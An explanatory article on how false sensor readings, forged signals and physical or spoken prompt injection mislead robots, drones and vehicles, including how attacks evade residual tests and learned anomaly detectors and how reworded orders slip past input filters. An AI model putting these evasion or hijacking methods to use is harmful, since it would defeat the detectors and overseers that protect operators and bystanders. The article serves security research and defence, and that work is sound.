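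## How can false sensor readings mislead an agent without raising an alarm?

Some attacks make a sensor's measurement false. A range sensor may report a clear aisle where a rack stands, or a drone's receiver may report a position 200 metres from its true position. An adversarial patch works differently, because the camera records it accurately and the model then misinterprets the image. If false measurements agree with one another, the usual checks for broken sensors do not detect them.

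Attackers can produce false readings either by forging the physical signal that a sensor measures, such as a radio wave, a laser pulse or a sound, or by changing the readings on the network between the sensor and the software. Researchers use the term "false-data injection" for replacing readings with misleading values.

Changing a reading in transit and feeding the sensor a forged signal call for different defences. If each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, the software can reject a value that someone changed on the way. Signing doesn't help against a forged signal, because the sensor measures that signal and signs the false result. But someone who forges signals has to get them to the sensor and has only rough control over the reading, whereas an attacker on the network can choose each value exactly.

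### Forged satellite signals, laser pulses and echoes

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of satellite signals. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time it sent the signal, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A timing error of one microsecond changes that distance by 300 metres. The receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs signals from at least four satellites.

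Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the format of the civilian ones is public. In spoofing, an attacker transmits imitations whose timing fits a false position. Jamming drowns out the real signals with stronger ones, and it is easy to notice because the receiver usually loses its position. A spoofing attack is also easy to notice if the position suddenly jumps. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, describes attacks that avoid the jump. The false signals gradually overpower the real ones, and the reported position drifts away smoothly. The attacker can usually control the position only to within metres, because of noise and because they rarely know exactly which receiver the target uses.

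In a field test published in 2014, Kerns, Humphreys and colleagues sent false satellite navigation signals to a hovering helicopter drone. The signals made the drone appear to be rising, so the autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to take over. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has offered signed navigation messages that receivers can check. An attacker can no longer invent a message for a receiver that checks the signatures, but can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, which falsifies the timing.

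A LiDAR sensor measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing the reflection, which takes about 67 nanoseconds to return from an object 10 metres away. A pulse from an attacker's laser that arrives at the right moment looks like a reflection from an object that isn't there. Enough false points form the shape of a vehicle, and other false pulses can mask the reflections from a real one. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, assumes an attacker beside the road who needs no access to the vehicle's model. It cites earlier work in which attackers injected thousands of points per frame.

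Zhang and colleagues are more cautious about what fake LiDAR objects can achieve on the road. A car brakes hard for an object directly in front of it, but nearby objects reflect so many points that they are difficult to fake convincingly, especially within 5 metres. Newer LiDARs also vary the timing of their pulses and check each reflection for a fingerprint, although researchers have attacked some of these too. The review describes a more feasible attack that exploits the car's prediction software. If a fake vehicle farther away appears to move towards the car's path for long enough, the software may predict a collision and make the car brake.

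Radar relies on echoes of radio waves and parking sensors on echoes of ultrasound, so false echoes can mislead both. Sound can also disturb a drone's accelerometers and gyroscopes, because certain frequencies make their tiny mechanical parts vibrate and the electronics register the vibration as movement. Such attacks need a carefully aligned source close to the sensor, and casing or background noise can make them fail.

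### Satellite interference in 2025 and 2026

Interference with satellite navigation is by far the best documented of these attacks outside the laboratory. The European Space Agency's *No signal left behind* (2026) reports that malicious interference affected more than 10,000 ships worldwide in the second quarter of 2025, eight times as many as in the first quarter. The count comes from GPSPatron, a company that sells interference monitoring, and includes jamming as well as spoofing, so it doesn't show how many ships received a false position without warning. Also in 2025, the UN agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly called for protection of the signals.

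Figures for aviation are older and depend heavily on the counting method. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, about 1,700 a month. A separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month. One event can affect many flights, and crews don't report every case.

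Better records of interference would help, and *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that logs the symptoms of interference and the aircraft's location at the time. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the communications systems that coordinate air traffic, which are a wider target than satellite navigation. Its report, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), states that attacks over the years, including spoofing and jamming, have delayed flights and put airport safety at risk. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration does not continuously monitor for such interference.

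Most of these ships and aircraft had crews who could check the reported position against radar, charts or the view outside. The figures therefore show how often the signal is unreliable, but give little evidence of how often it has misled an autonomous agent.

### How the residual test works, and how to pass it

Many physical systems have more sensors than they strictly need, and engineers use the extra readings to catch errors. State estimation finds the values of the unknown quantities that best fit all the readings. A model of the process then predicts each sensor's reading from these values, and a large difference between the actual and predicted readings, called the residual, triggers an alarm.

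Suppose three equally accurate sensors on the warehouse vehicle measure the distance to the same rack, and all read 5 metres. The best estimate is their average, 5, and every residual (the reading minus the estimate) is zero. If an attacker raises one reading to 8, the estimate becomes 6 and the residuals are −1, −1 and 2, the largest of which points to the false reading. If the attacker instead raises all three readings to 7, the estimate becomes 7 and every residual is still zero, but the vehicle has two metres less room than its software has calculated.

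If an attacker changes two of the three readings so that they are 5, 8 and 8, the estimate is 7 and the residuals are −2, 1 and 1. The test raises an alarm, but a program that discards the reading with the largest residual in magnitude would remove the 5, which is the only correct reading.

Power engineers had known about errors that support one another for decades and had developed ways to find them. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, pointed out that all of these methods still relied on the residual to decide whether anything was wrong in the first place. A grid's control centre collects readings z from meters and uses them to estimate the state x, such as the voltage angles at points across the grid. In the simplified linear model that they studied,

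z = Hx + e

The matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state, and e is measurement error. The best estimate is

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The control centre raises an alarm if the length of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, is greater than a threshold τ.

An attacker adds a list of false changes, a, to the readings. Suppose they choose a = Hc, where c is any error they would like to cause in the estimate. Putting Hc into the formula for the estimate gives (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = c, so the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c. The new residual is

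(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is exactly the old one. In the example with three sensors, H is a column of three ones, c is 2 and a is (2, 2, 2). A change of (0, 0, 3) doesn't have this form, so it leaves a residual. A stricter threshold would not help, because the attack adds nothing to the residual, and it would cause more false alarms on ordinary days. Many satellite receivers run a similar test when they receive more than four satellites. A set of forged signals that all fit the same false position passes it for the same reason.

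The attack is difficult because the attacker must know H, which depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and must be able to alter the right meters. They may not need to alter many, though. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu, Ning and Reiter found that altering 10 was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen state variable.

Because the attacker must alter particular meters, the defender can respond by protecting some of them. If the attacker cannot alter one of the vehicle's sensors, that sensor still reads 5, and any change to the others leaves a residual. In the linear model, if a grid operator protects enough meters to determine the whole state, every attack of the form Hc must alter at least one protected meter.

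*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) extends the argument to real grids, which are not linear. The laws of electricity allow only certain combinations of readings. A residual test measures how far the actual readings are from the nearest allowed combination, so an attacker can change the readings from one allowed combination to another without increasing that distance. The same limit applies to detectors that learn the allowed combinations from data.

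Xiao and Weng also reduced how much an attacker must know about the grid. They trained a neural network on past readings and built the general form of the power equations into it, but not the layout of the particular grid. In simulated grids of 14 to 200 connection points, they used the network to generate false readings that residual tests had trouble telling from real ones. Past readings are not public, but grid operators increasingly pass them to outside companies for analysis. The residual tests check one set of readings at a time, so a check on how readings change from minute to minute might still catch a jump too fast to be real.

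### Staying hidden while the process changes

A detector that follows a process over time predicts the next reading from the last estimate and the commands the controller has sent, so an attacker must also account for those commands to evade it. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) compares attacks by what the attacker knows about the system, what data they can read and what they can alter.

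| Attack | Must know | Must read | Must alter | Why the readings look normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing about the model, for the false readings | The sensor data to be replayed | The same sensor data, plus the process itself to do harm | They are real readings from an earlier time |
| Covert | The full system, in detail | All sensor readings and commands | All sensor readings and commands | The attacker subtracts the effect of the false commands |
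| Zero-dynamics | An exact model of the process | Nothing | Commands | The harmful movement doesn't affect what the sensors measure |
| Bias injection | Part of the model | Nothing | Some readings or commands | A constant error builds up slowly and stays below the alarm threshold |

A replay attack needs the least expertise. The attacker records sensor readings during normal operation, then plays them back to the control room while interfering with the process. Teixeira and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers pumped water out of an irrigation system while false level readings hid the loss. The Stuxnet malware also replayed normal readings while it sabotaged an industrial process.

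Replaying recorded sensor readings works best when the process is steady and the attacker controls every relevant sensor. If some sensors are still accurate, their readings may contradict the recording. One countermeasure is to add small random variations to the commands. An earlier recording cannot contain the process's response to these variations, so the missing response reveals the replay.

A covert attacker can get round that check by reading the commands and calculating how the process should respond. For example, they might add 0.2 metres per second to the warehouse vehicle's speed command and subtract 0.2 from the measured speed, so that the controller receives the speed its own command should produce. This takes a very good model of the process and access to every relevant channel. If the wheels slip on a wet floor, the attacker's calculation may no longer match the vehicle's actual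 motion.

A zero-dynamics attack leaves the sensor readings alone and changes only commands. As a simple illustration, suppose a plant measures only the total amount of water in two connected tanks. An attacker who pumps water from one to the other can make the second tank overflow while the total stays the same. In more complicated processes, the attacker calculates a sequence of commands

aₖ = gνᵏ

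where k counts time steps, g is a fixed pattern of commands and ν is a number that depends on the process. If the size of ν is below 1, the attack dies away. If it is above 1, the attack grows. With ν = 1.1, the command is about 117 times as large after 50 steps, and the measured outputs still hardly change. The concealment is not perfect, because the attack starts from a state that doesn't quite match the calculation, and a large mismatch can trigger an alarm. Changed controller settings can also leave the usual residual unaffected, as Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Stable but Unsafe*, show.

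### What changes when the system uses AI

The attacks above work even on systems without AI. In systems that use AI, the alarm is often a learned model. Engineers can rarely write exact equations for a whole factory, so they train a network on normal readings. A common type, the autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs each set of readings, and a large reconstruction error counts as an anomaly. This is a residual test with a learned model in place of the equations. An attacker can search for false readings that the network reconstructs well, much like searching for an adversarial image.

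*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises two studies in which false sensor readings hid attacks from learned detectors. Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, by altering an average of 2.87 of the 12 sensors that the detector monitored. Erba and colleagues found that simple replay performed poorly when they controlled fewer than 95% of the monitored values, whereas readings optimised against the detector could hide an attack with only some of the sensors. Their black-box attacks transferred between three types of network and ran in real time on an industrial testbed. Together the studies suggest that a learned detector makes crude replay harder but only slightly hinders an attacker who adapts to it. The attack in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* itself changes when a detector receives its data and leaves the values intact.

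Attackers can also corrupt a detector before anyone switches it on. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes work in which Islam and colleagues poisoned the calculation that sets the alarm threshold from past data. If the threshold is too high, the detector can measure an attack correctly and still raise no alarm.

Hatami and colleagues warn that generative models can produce new, physically consistent sensor data, such as heat readings or LiDAR scans, that gets past standard anomaly detectors. Unlike a replayed recording, generated data can be made to fit the current weather, load or position. The difficult part is keeping the data consistent across sensors, because a detector that models the links between them may reject a change to only one. The attacker also still needs a way into the network or a means of forging the physical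 signal.

A language-model planner may not notice when a sensor report makes no sense. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested this on a simulated wheeled robot. The robot's software turned LiDAR readings into a short text that listed eight directions as clear or blocked, then inserted it into the instructions for a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A false obstacle ahead made the robot turn left. False obstacles on all sides made it stop, and so did false obstacles everywhere except straight ahead, where the path was open. All three attacks worked every time, with a reported sample size of 30.

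A conventional planner with the same readings might well have stopped too. The experiment therefore shows that the language model added no check on the readings, but it doesn't show that the model created a new vulnerability. A text filter for hostile orders also missed the attack, because it examined only the user's messages and the false obstacles arrived as sensor data.

The attacker must be able to publish messages inside the robot's software, and Dorzhiev acknowledges that the same person could send motor commands directly. The advantage of false obstacles is that the logs show a robot reacting sensibly to its surroundings. Authenticating internal messages would stop this attack. ROS 2, the widely used robot software in the test, supports authentication but leaves it off by default.

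### Does combining sensors solve the problem?

Combining several kinds of sensor, known as sensor fusion, makes many attacks harder. A forged radio signal can shift the position a satellite receiver reports, but it doesn't affect the LiDAR's measurements of nearby walls. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues examined, only 4 had been tested against a system with fusion, so many published success rates may overstate how well the attacks work on vehicles that use it.

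The protection that sensor fusion gives depends on how much weight each sensor carries. In a common method, the weight is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the sensor's typical error. Suppose a car's satellite position has a typical error of 1 metre and its LiDAR position 0.1 metres. The satellite position then gets about 1% of the weight, and a false shift of 10 metres moves the combined position by only 10 centimetres. On an open road with few landmarks, the LiDAR error might grow to 2 metres. The satellite position then gets 80% of the weight, and the same false shift moves the combined position by 8 metres. Zhang and colleagues review a study in which Shen and colleagues timed satellite spoofing for such periods, when it could override the better sensors, and shifted the combined position far enough to take a car off the road.

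Combining sensors helps most when the second measurement works on a different principle and the attacker cannot reach it. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) designed false laser returns to mislead vehicles that find their position by matching LiDAR scans. The attack worked even in cities and buildings, where earlier attacks had failed because there were plenty of real features to match. They then compared the scan-matching result with the vehicle's movement according to its inertial sensors, which need no outside signal. The comparison detected the attacks and limited the drift in position. Small errors in inertial estimates add up over time, so these estimates are better at exposing a sudden false movement than a very slow one.

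Several sensors can also share a weakness. Cao and colleagues made an object that neither a camera nor a LiDAR detected, so both indicated a clear road. Some vehicles use their satellite position to correct LiDAR scans for their own movement, so a false position can distort the scans as well. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an attacker could exploit this precisely, because the published method requires the victim's own LiDAR data. Combining sensor data also depends on timing. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data in a recorded driving scene by one second, a detector that combined it with camera images missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

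Adding more machines doesn't necessarily remove the shared weakness either. Drones in a formation can check their satellite-derived positions against the distances between them. If forged signals shift every drone's calculated position by the same amount, the distances still match, just as raising all three range readings left no residual. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a structural blind spot and uses an absolute reference, such as a landmark at a known location, as a defence. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) looks for evidence that the signals come from a nearby transmitter. The direction and distance to such a transmitter differ noticeably from drone to drone, but hardly differ for a real satellite because it is so far away.

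Even when sensors disagree, the agent has to decide which one to trust. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes attackers who use ordinary mirrors to make objects appear in LiDAR data or disappear from it. The mirrors reflect the sensor's own laser light, so there is no forged pulse to detect. A false object may have no counterpart in the camera image, but a vehicle that ignores everything only the LiDAR detects may hit a person the camera missed in the dark. If it brakes for every such object, an attacker can use a mirror to stop it.

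## How can signs and speech replace the operator's instructions?

A warehouse vehicle with a language-model planner has to read text around it to do its job, such as the label on pallet 14 and the number on the wall at bay 3. An attacker can therefore use a sign for prompt injection, for example to redirect the vehicle to bay 7. Checks for forged signals or adversarial patches don't catch such a sign, because it is real and the vehicle reads it correctly.

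### One input for orders and observations

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a vision-language model with an equation that, slightly simplified, is

y = f(v(I), t(p))

Here p is the written prompt, which includes the operator's order, and I is the camera image. The functions v and t convert the image and the prompt into numerical representations of the same kind, and the language model f combines them to produce the output text y. In a conventional program, an engineer can store the destination and the text from signs in separate variables and let only the operator's messages change the destination. A vision-language model has no such barrier because the order and the sign text enter the same calculation, so words on a sign can affect the plan much as words in the order do.

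Developers train models to give priority to some parts of the input, such as the standing instructions that come with a product. But the model learns this priority from examples, as a tendency, and no separate program enforces it. Text in a scene also has no explicit provenance, meaning no record of who put it there, as Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* A sign's official appearance is weak evidence of its source, because an attacker can make a sign look official.

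### Jailbreaks came first

The best-known early attacks on robots with language models used the order channel. In a jailbreak, someone words a harmful request so that a model complies even though its developers trained it to refuse. RoboPAIR, published in 2024, automated this for robots. Robey (2025), in *Jailbreaking AI-Controlled Robots*, describes the method as a dialogue between language models in which one keeps rewording a request until the other complies. Unlike a chatbot's answer, a robot's answer must also contain commands that the machine can execute. According to Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026), in *When Prompts Control Robots*, RoboPAIR therefore also fitted its requests to the command format of the robot's controller.

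RoboPAIR had a success rate of 100%, but Dorzhiev notes that it used samples of only five. In Dorzhiev's own simulated tests of injected text, one model seemed fully vulnerable after five runs, but the attacks succeeded in 61% of 100 runs. RoboPAIR is still good evidence that refusal training in a chatbot doesn't make a robot safe.

To jailbreak a robot, an attacker must be able to give it instructions. In a warehouse, this may limit the attack to staff and intruders. A robot that talks to the public is more exposed. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* mentions that Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot can act as a tour guide with the help of ChatGPT, and every visitor can speak to a tour guide. An attacker who uses a sign doesn't need to give the robot an order. The operator makes an ordinary request, and the attacker only has to put text in front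 of the robot's camera.

### The CHAI experiments

In CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI), the attacker is outside the vehicle and can display a sign, but can't touch the vehicle or alter its camera images. The attack is black-box, and the attacker can test images on the model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the task and the model's standing instructions. This assumption favors the attacker, although they argue that such information often appears in product documents or leaks.

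A sign with a plain order often fails. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, a driving system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly stopped despite two different signs telling it to go. When the researchers changed only the colours of one sign, the system drove on. CHAI therefore searches for both wording and appearance. A second language model proposes short phrases and receives feedback on which ones worked. An optimisation program then looks for the best combination of phrase and colours. The search covers many images of a scene because the attacker can't know exactly where the vehicle will be when it reads the sign.

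Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker's sign was on the roof crowded with people. The second used CloudTrack, which searches drone images for a vehicle that matches a written description, and the sign was meant to make it identify a civilian car as a police car. The third used DriveLM, a driving system that answers a series of questions about six camera images before it chooses an action. The sign carried an instruction to go or turn when the car should have braked, for example for people on a crossing.

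The table shows how often, in per cent, the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. "New images" are images the researchers did not use in the search for a sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, images used in the search | GPT-4o, new images | GPT-4o, new images without a sign | InternVL, new images | InternVL, new images without a sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.75 | 71.38 | 0.00 | 52.22 | 21.88 |
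| Tracking | 92.00 | 91.00 | 0.00 | 66.50 | 15.00 |
| Driving | 81.78 | 81.92 | 2.08 | 51.25 | 33.08 |

With GPT-4o, the signs worked about as well on new images as on those from the search. InternVL2.5, a much smaller model with public weights, gave the attacker's answer for a third of the driving images even without a sign, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points of the 51.25%. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to hijack on new images because it reads text better.

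Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen phrases in plain colours succeeded 25.50% of the time, while optimised colours on a poorly chosen phrase succeeded only 6.30% of the time. Combining well-chosen phrases with optimised colours gave the 72.75% in the table. The researchers also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the drone's view changed as it moved. The drone landed on the hazardous roof in 92% of runs with the sign, and always chose the safe roof without it.

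For the physical test, the researchers parked one small robotic car in front of another, so the correct decision was to stop. They printed the signs and photographed the scene from the second car in different light and from different positions. GPT-4o gave the order to proceed in 87.76% of cases with a sign on the parked car, 92.50% with a sign beside the route, and 4.28% with no sign. InternVL's figures were 54.29%, 42.14% and 17.40%. These percentages count the models' decisions, not collisions. The researchers did not test a harmless sign for comparison, but the mere presence of a sign seems unlikely to explain GPT-4o's rise of more than 80 percentage points.

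GPT-4o's written explanations show that it had noticed the obstacle. In one example, it described the robotic vehicle ahead and said that moving forward could cause a collision, but it gave the order to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Such explanations don't always reveal what caused a model's decision, but if this one is accurate, the model gave the sign too much weight.

The three tasks also differ in what the signs do. A sign that tells a car to proceed gives an order, whereas a false police marking or a notice that a crowded roof is safe misinforms the drone about the scene. The drone still pursues the operator's goal when it acts on this false information. CHAI's success rates therefore combine goal manipulation with deception by text, and a defence against unauthorised orders would address only goal manipulation.

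### How close the sign has to be

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker with less information, who knows the system's name but not the user's request and can't test signs on the deployed system. They chose wording that models could read reliably and placed it where a separate vision model's attention was concentrated. Success rates for six models on a real ground vehicle ranged from 80% to 98%, with an attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen word. Producing a single word is a weaker result than causing a completed manoeuvre, though the word "stop" may be enough for an attack on a navigation system.

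Distance and angle limited the attack. With GPT-4o, it succeeded 93% of the time at 1 metre, 70% at 4 metres and 36% at 5 metres. Its success rate by viewing angle was 93% from straight ahead, 69% at 45 degrees and 12% at 60 degrees. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewing angle, which is hard to reconcile with the 12% rate at 60 degrees. Larger letters would presumably extend the range. A vehicle driving towards a sign also gets a better view of it with every frame, so a sign beside a planned route can fail at first and succeed a few seconds later.

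### Results with newer models

Both models in the CHAI study and most of those that Ling and colleagues tested date from 2024. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, included two models from 2025. They photographed fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets on a table under a robot arm, with a printed note below the baskets. The operator's order, given in one of three wordings, was to put a fruit in the blue basket. Each model returned a plan, but the arm did not carry it out.

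Across 20 notes, the attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note that wished the reader a nice day never produced the result an attacker wanted, so the attacks succeeded because of the notes' content rather than the presence of paper.

These rates are far below those of CHAI, partly because Samarakoon and colleagues wrote a fixed set of notes, several of them weak, and did not optimise them for each model. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes disguised as messages from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in 56.7% to 80.0% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the operator's wording. One of these notes averaged 80% across all three models. An attacker would choose that note, so the overall average understates the risk.

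Notes that proposed a different sorting rule worked better when the operator's order was more detailed. They failed in every trial when the operator only named the blue basket, but succeeded in 20.0% of trials with GPT-4o and 38.0% with Gemini when the operator also explained the rule for all the baskets. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that this is because the operator has stated a rule that the note can replace.

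They also looked at whether each model's written reasoning mentioned the note. Since 99.9% of successful attacks involved such a mention, the success rate is roughly a product:

success rate ≈ share of trials that mention the note × share of those in which the attack succeeds

| Model | Mentions the note | Attack succeeds when mentioned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
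| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The attack had similar overall success rates against GPT-4o and Gemini, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mentioned the note less often, but when it did, it usually followed the note's instructions. If a developer improved only GPT-4o's reading of small text, the model might become easier to hijack. Mentions are an imperfect measure of noticing because a model can take in a note without mentioning it, but they help separate noticing a text from obeying it, which a single success rate can't do.

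Dorzhiev tested five language models with a simulated wheeled robot that read its orders from labels on objects. The newest model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, followed the injected order in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs, depending on the order's form. Larger models were not safer, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters followed the injected order every time, and so did a Gemma model with about 4 billion. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted a blunt request to disregard earlier instructions but always followed orders that imitated the formatting of system messages, which suggests that their training had covered familiar phrases but not injected orders in general. The robot's design also made the task unusually hard, because the genuine order and the false one were on the same label.

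Commercial models have changed quickly since GPT-4o, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for a robot that runs a model from late 2026. Because results varied between models of similar age, a robot's owner would have to test the particular model in use, and test it again after each update.

### Spoken orders from strangers

A robot that takes spoken orders has the same problem. Speech recognition converts a voice into text, and unless the system checks who is speaking, the language model receives a stranger's words in the same form as the operator's.

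Such attacks can do more than change a robot's task. At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, Chinese developers used voice commands or wireless links to take full control of commercial robots, which then spread the attack to other robots, according to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*.

Qu, Xu and Xiao presented *Skynet Starter Kit*, a security assessment of Unitree robots, at the hacker conference 39C3 in Germany in December 2025. They used prompt injection against the robots' built-in AI agent to gain root-level control of the computer. Such an attack goes beyond changing a robot's goals and takes over the robot itself. A language model that can only choose between "left" and "right" limits what an injected order can do, but if the model can run programs on the robot, so can whoever controls its input.

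Prompt injection was one of several ways to attack the robots. Qu and colleagues also found flaws in the robots' Bluetooth and radio links, and a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 humanoid connected to the internet. The researchers estimated that the company had sold more than 50,000 of this model, according to heise online's *39C3*. Unlike a voice attack, the cloud attack did not need someone or something within earshot of each robot.

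Poor sound quality may offer less protection than hoped. Dorzhiev made synthetic recordings of three injected orders, ran them through speech recognition and passed the text to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The simulated robot obeyed the orders in 30, 30 and 29 of 30 runs, and the one failure was a timeout. The third transcription had a word error rate of 91.7%, but the model still identified the destination. However, Dorzhiev transcribed each recording only once and reused the text, so the runs don't test the effect of different voices, rooms or microphones.

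Warehouse vehicles could accept spoken orders only from headsets paired with them. This doesn't work for a tour-guide robot, which has to answer strangers. Such a robot could still answer questions from anyone but accept route changes only from staff.

### "Road Closed" and "TURN RIGHT"

A developer can't simply remove all text in the surroundings, because some of it is relevant. A driverless vehicle must obey a "Road Closed" sign even when its passenger has told it to drive on, but it must ignore a billboard with the words "TURN RIGHT". The vehicle can't decide from the words alone, because the same "TURN RIGHT" next to a roadblock may be an instruction it should follow. Chang and colleagues call this problem trust-boundary confusion.

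They describe two kinds of error. An agent "fails closed" when it ignores a genuine warning and "fails open" when it follows misleading text. In engineering, a system that fails closed usually goes into a safe state, but here the agent may drive into a hole in the road. When they edited the two signs into pictures of real streets, an unprotected model made both errors. It turned right because of the billboard, although it had been told to drive ahead, and it drove past the "Road Closed" sign.

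In their larger tests on seven models, the researchers added helpful or misleading text to images and checked whether the resulting plan moved closer to the user's request or to the added text. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the plan moved closer to the added text, with and without the researchers' defence.

| Model | Misleading text, no defence | Helpful text, no defence | Misleading text, with defence | Helpful text, with defence |
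|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 | 45.3 | 0.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 65.0 | 0.7 | 99.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 90.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 38.0 |

GPT-5 would have scored perfectly on a security test that used only misleading text. However, its result for helpful text shows that it ignored nearly all the text in the images, although it could read the text when asked. A vehicle that behaved like this would be hard to hijack with a sign, but it would be dangerous near roadworks because it would ignore genuine signs too.

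The defence calls a model three times. The first call lists all text and symbols in the image. The second compares this list with the user's request and safety rules for the setting, and classifies the text as helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan, following the text if it is helpful and otherwise following the user's request. In the street pictures, the protected system ignored the billboard and stopped at the closed road.

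The first two steps are both necessary. When Chang and colleagues used the first without the second, Gemini followed misleading text in 36.0% of cases, up from 5.5%, and Claude in 29.1%, up from 11.5%. The first step had drawn the models' attention to the text without helping them assess it. With the second step alone, both models almost entirely stopped responding to helpful text.

The researchers then used more forceful wording against a photo-editing agent based on GPT-4o. The most successful version worked in 28.67% of cases without the defence and 0.67% with it. The defence kept every version's success rate at or below 5.33%, while the agent followed helpful text in at least 80.67% of cases. A simpler filter that removed every written instruction blocked all the misleading text, but also all the helpful text. The defence did much worse against faint image noise optimised by a white-box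 attacker, which succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases.

These results are good, but 250 of the 350 cases in the main evaluation involved photo editing, a setting unlike a road. The helpful text in those cases was a copyright notice or a request not to change the picture. For a real robot arm and edited street scenes, the researchers gave only individual examples of the defence. The defence also takes longer because it calls a model three times instead of once, and Chang and colleagues say the delay could matter in driving.

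More fundamentally, the second step checks whether a text is plausible but can't establish who wrote it. A convincing fake "Road Closed" sign would probably still stop the vehicle, because the defence is meant to let the vehicle obey such signs. The same sign would stop most human drivers. The defence should therefore work better against redirection, where the attacker needs the vehicle to do something odd, than against disruption, where a false safety warning is enough. To detect the forgery, the vehicle would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the road authority's list of closures or a call to its operator.

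### What input filters can and cannot stop

Samarakoon and colleagues compared three simpler defences that work on the input or the instructions. The first warns the model in its instructions to ignore text in the scene. The second asks the model in a separate call whether its plan matches the operator's order. The third covers all text in the image before the model receives it. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

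| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Warning in the instructions | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Separate check of the plan | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| All text covered | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The warning is very easy to add, but its effectiveness depends on the model. With GPT-4o, two of the notes still succeeded every time under the most detailed form of the order. Covering the text worked perfectly here because the robot could recognise fruit and baskets without reading, but a warehouse vehicle could not find pallet 14 if all text were covered. Ling and colleagues found the same trade-off. In their tests, covering all text gave the best protection. Covering only suspicious words kept useful signs readable but let more attacks through, because a harmful order can be written without such words.

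Dorzhiev tested whether an attacker could get around a filter of this kind. The filter's first stage looks for known phrases and patterns, and passes doubtful messages to a second language model for a decision. The filter blocked all the standard attacks and none of 20 harmless commands. Dorzhiev then tried 19 reworded or disguised orders, 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 trials (10.2%) succeeded.

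All the failures in that average came from two of the 19 orders, one of which succeeded in 30 of 30 trials and the other in 28. The first stage had classified both as clean, so the second stage never examined them. An attacker who finds such a wording can keep using it and succeed nearly every time.

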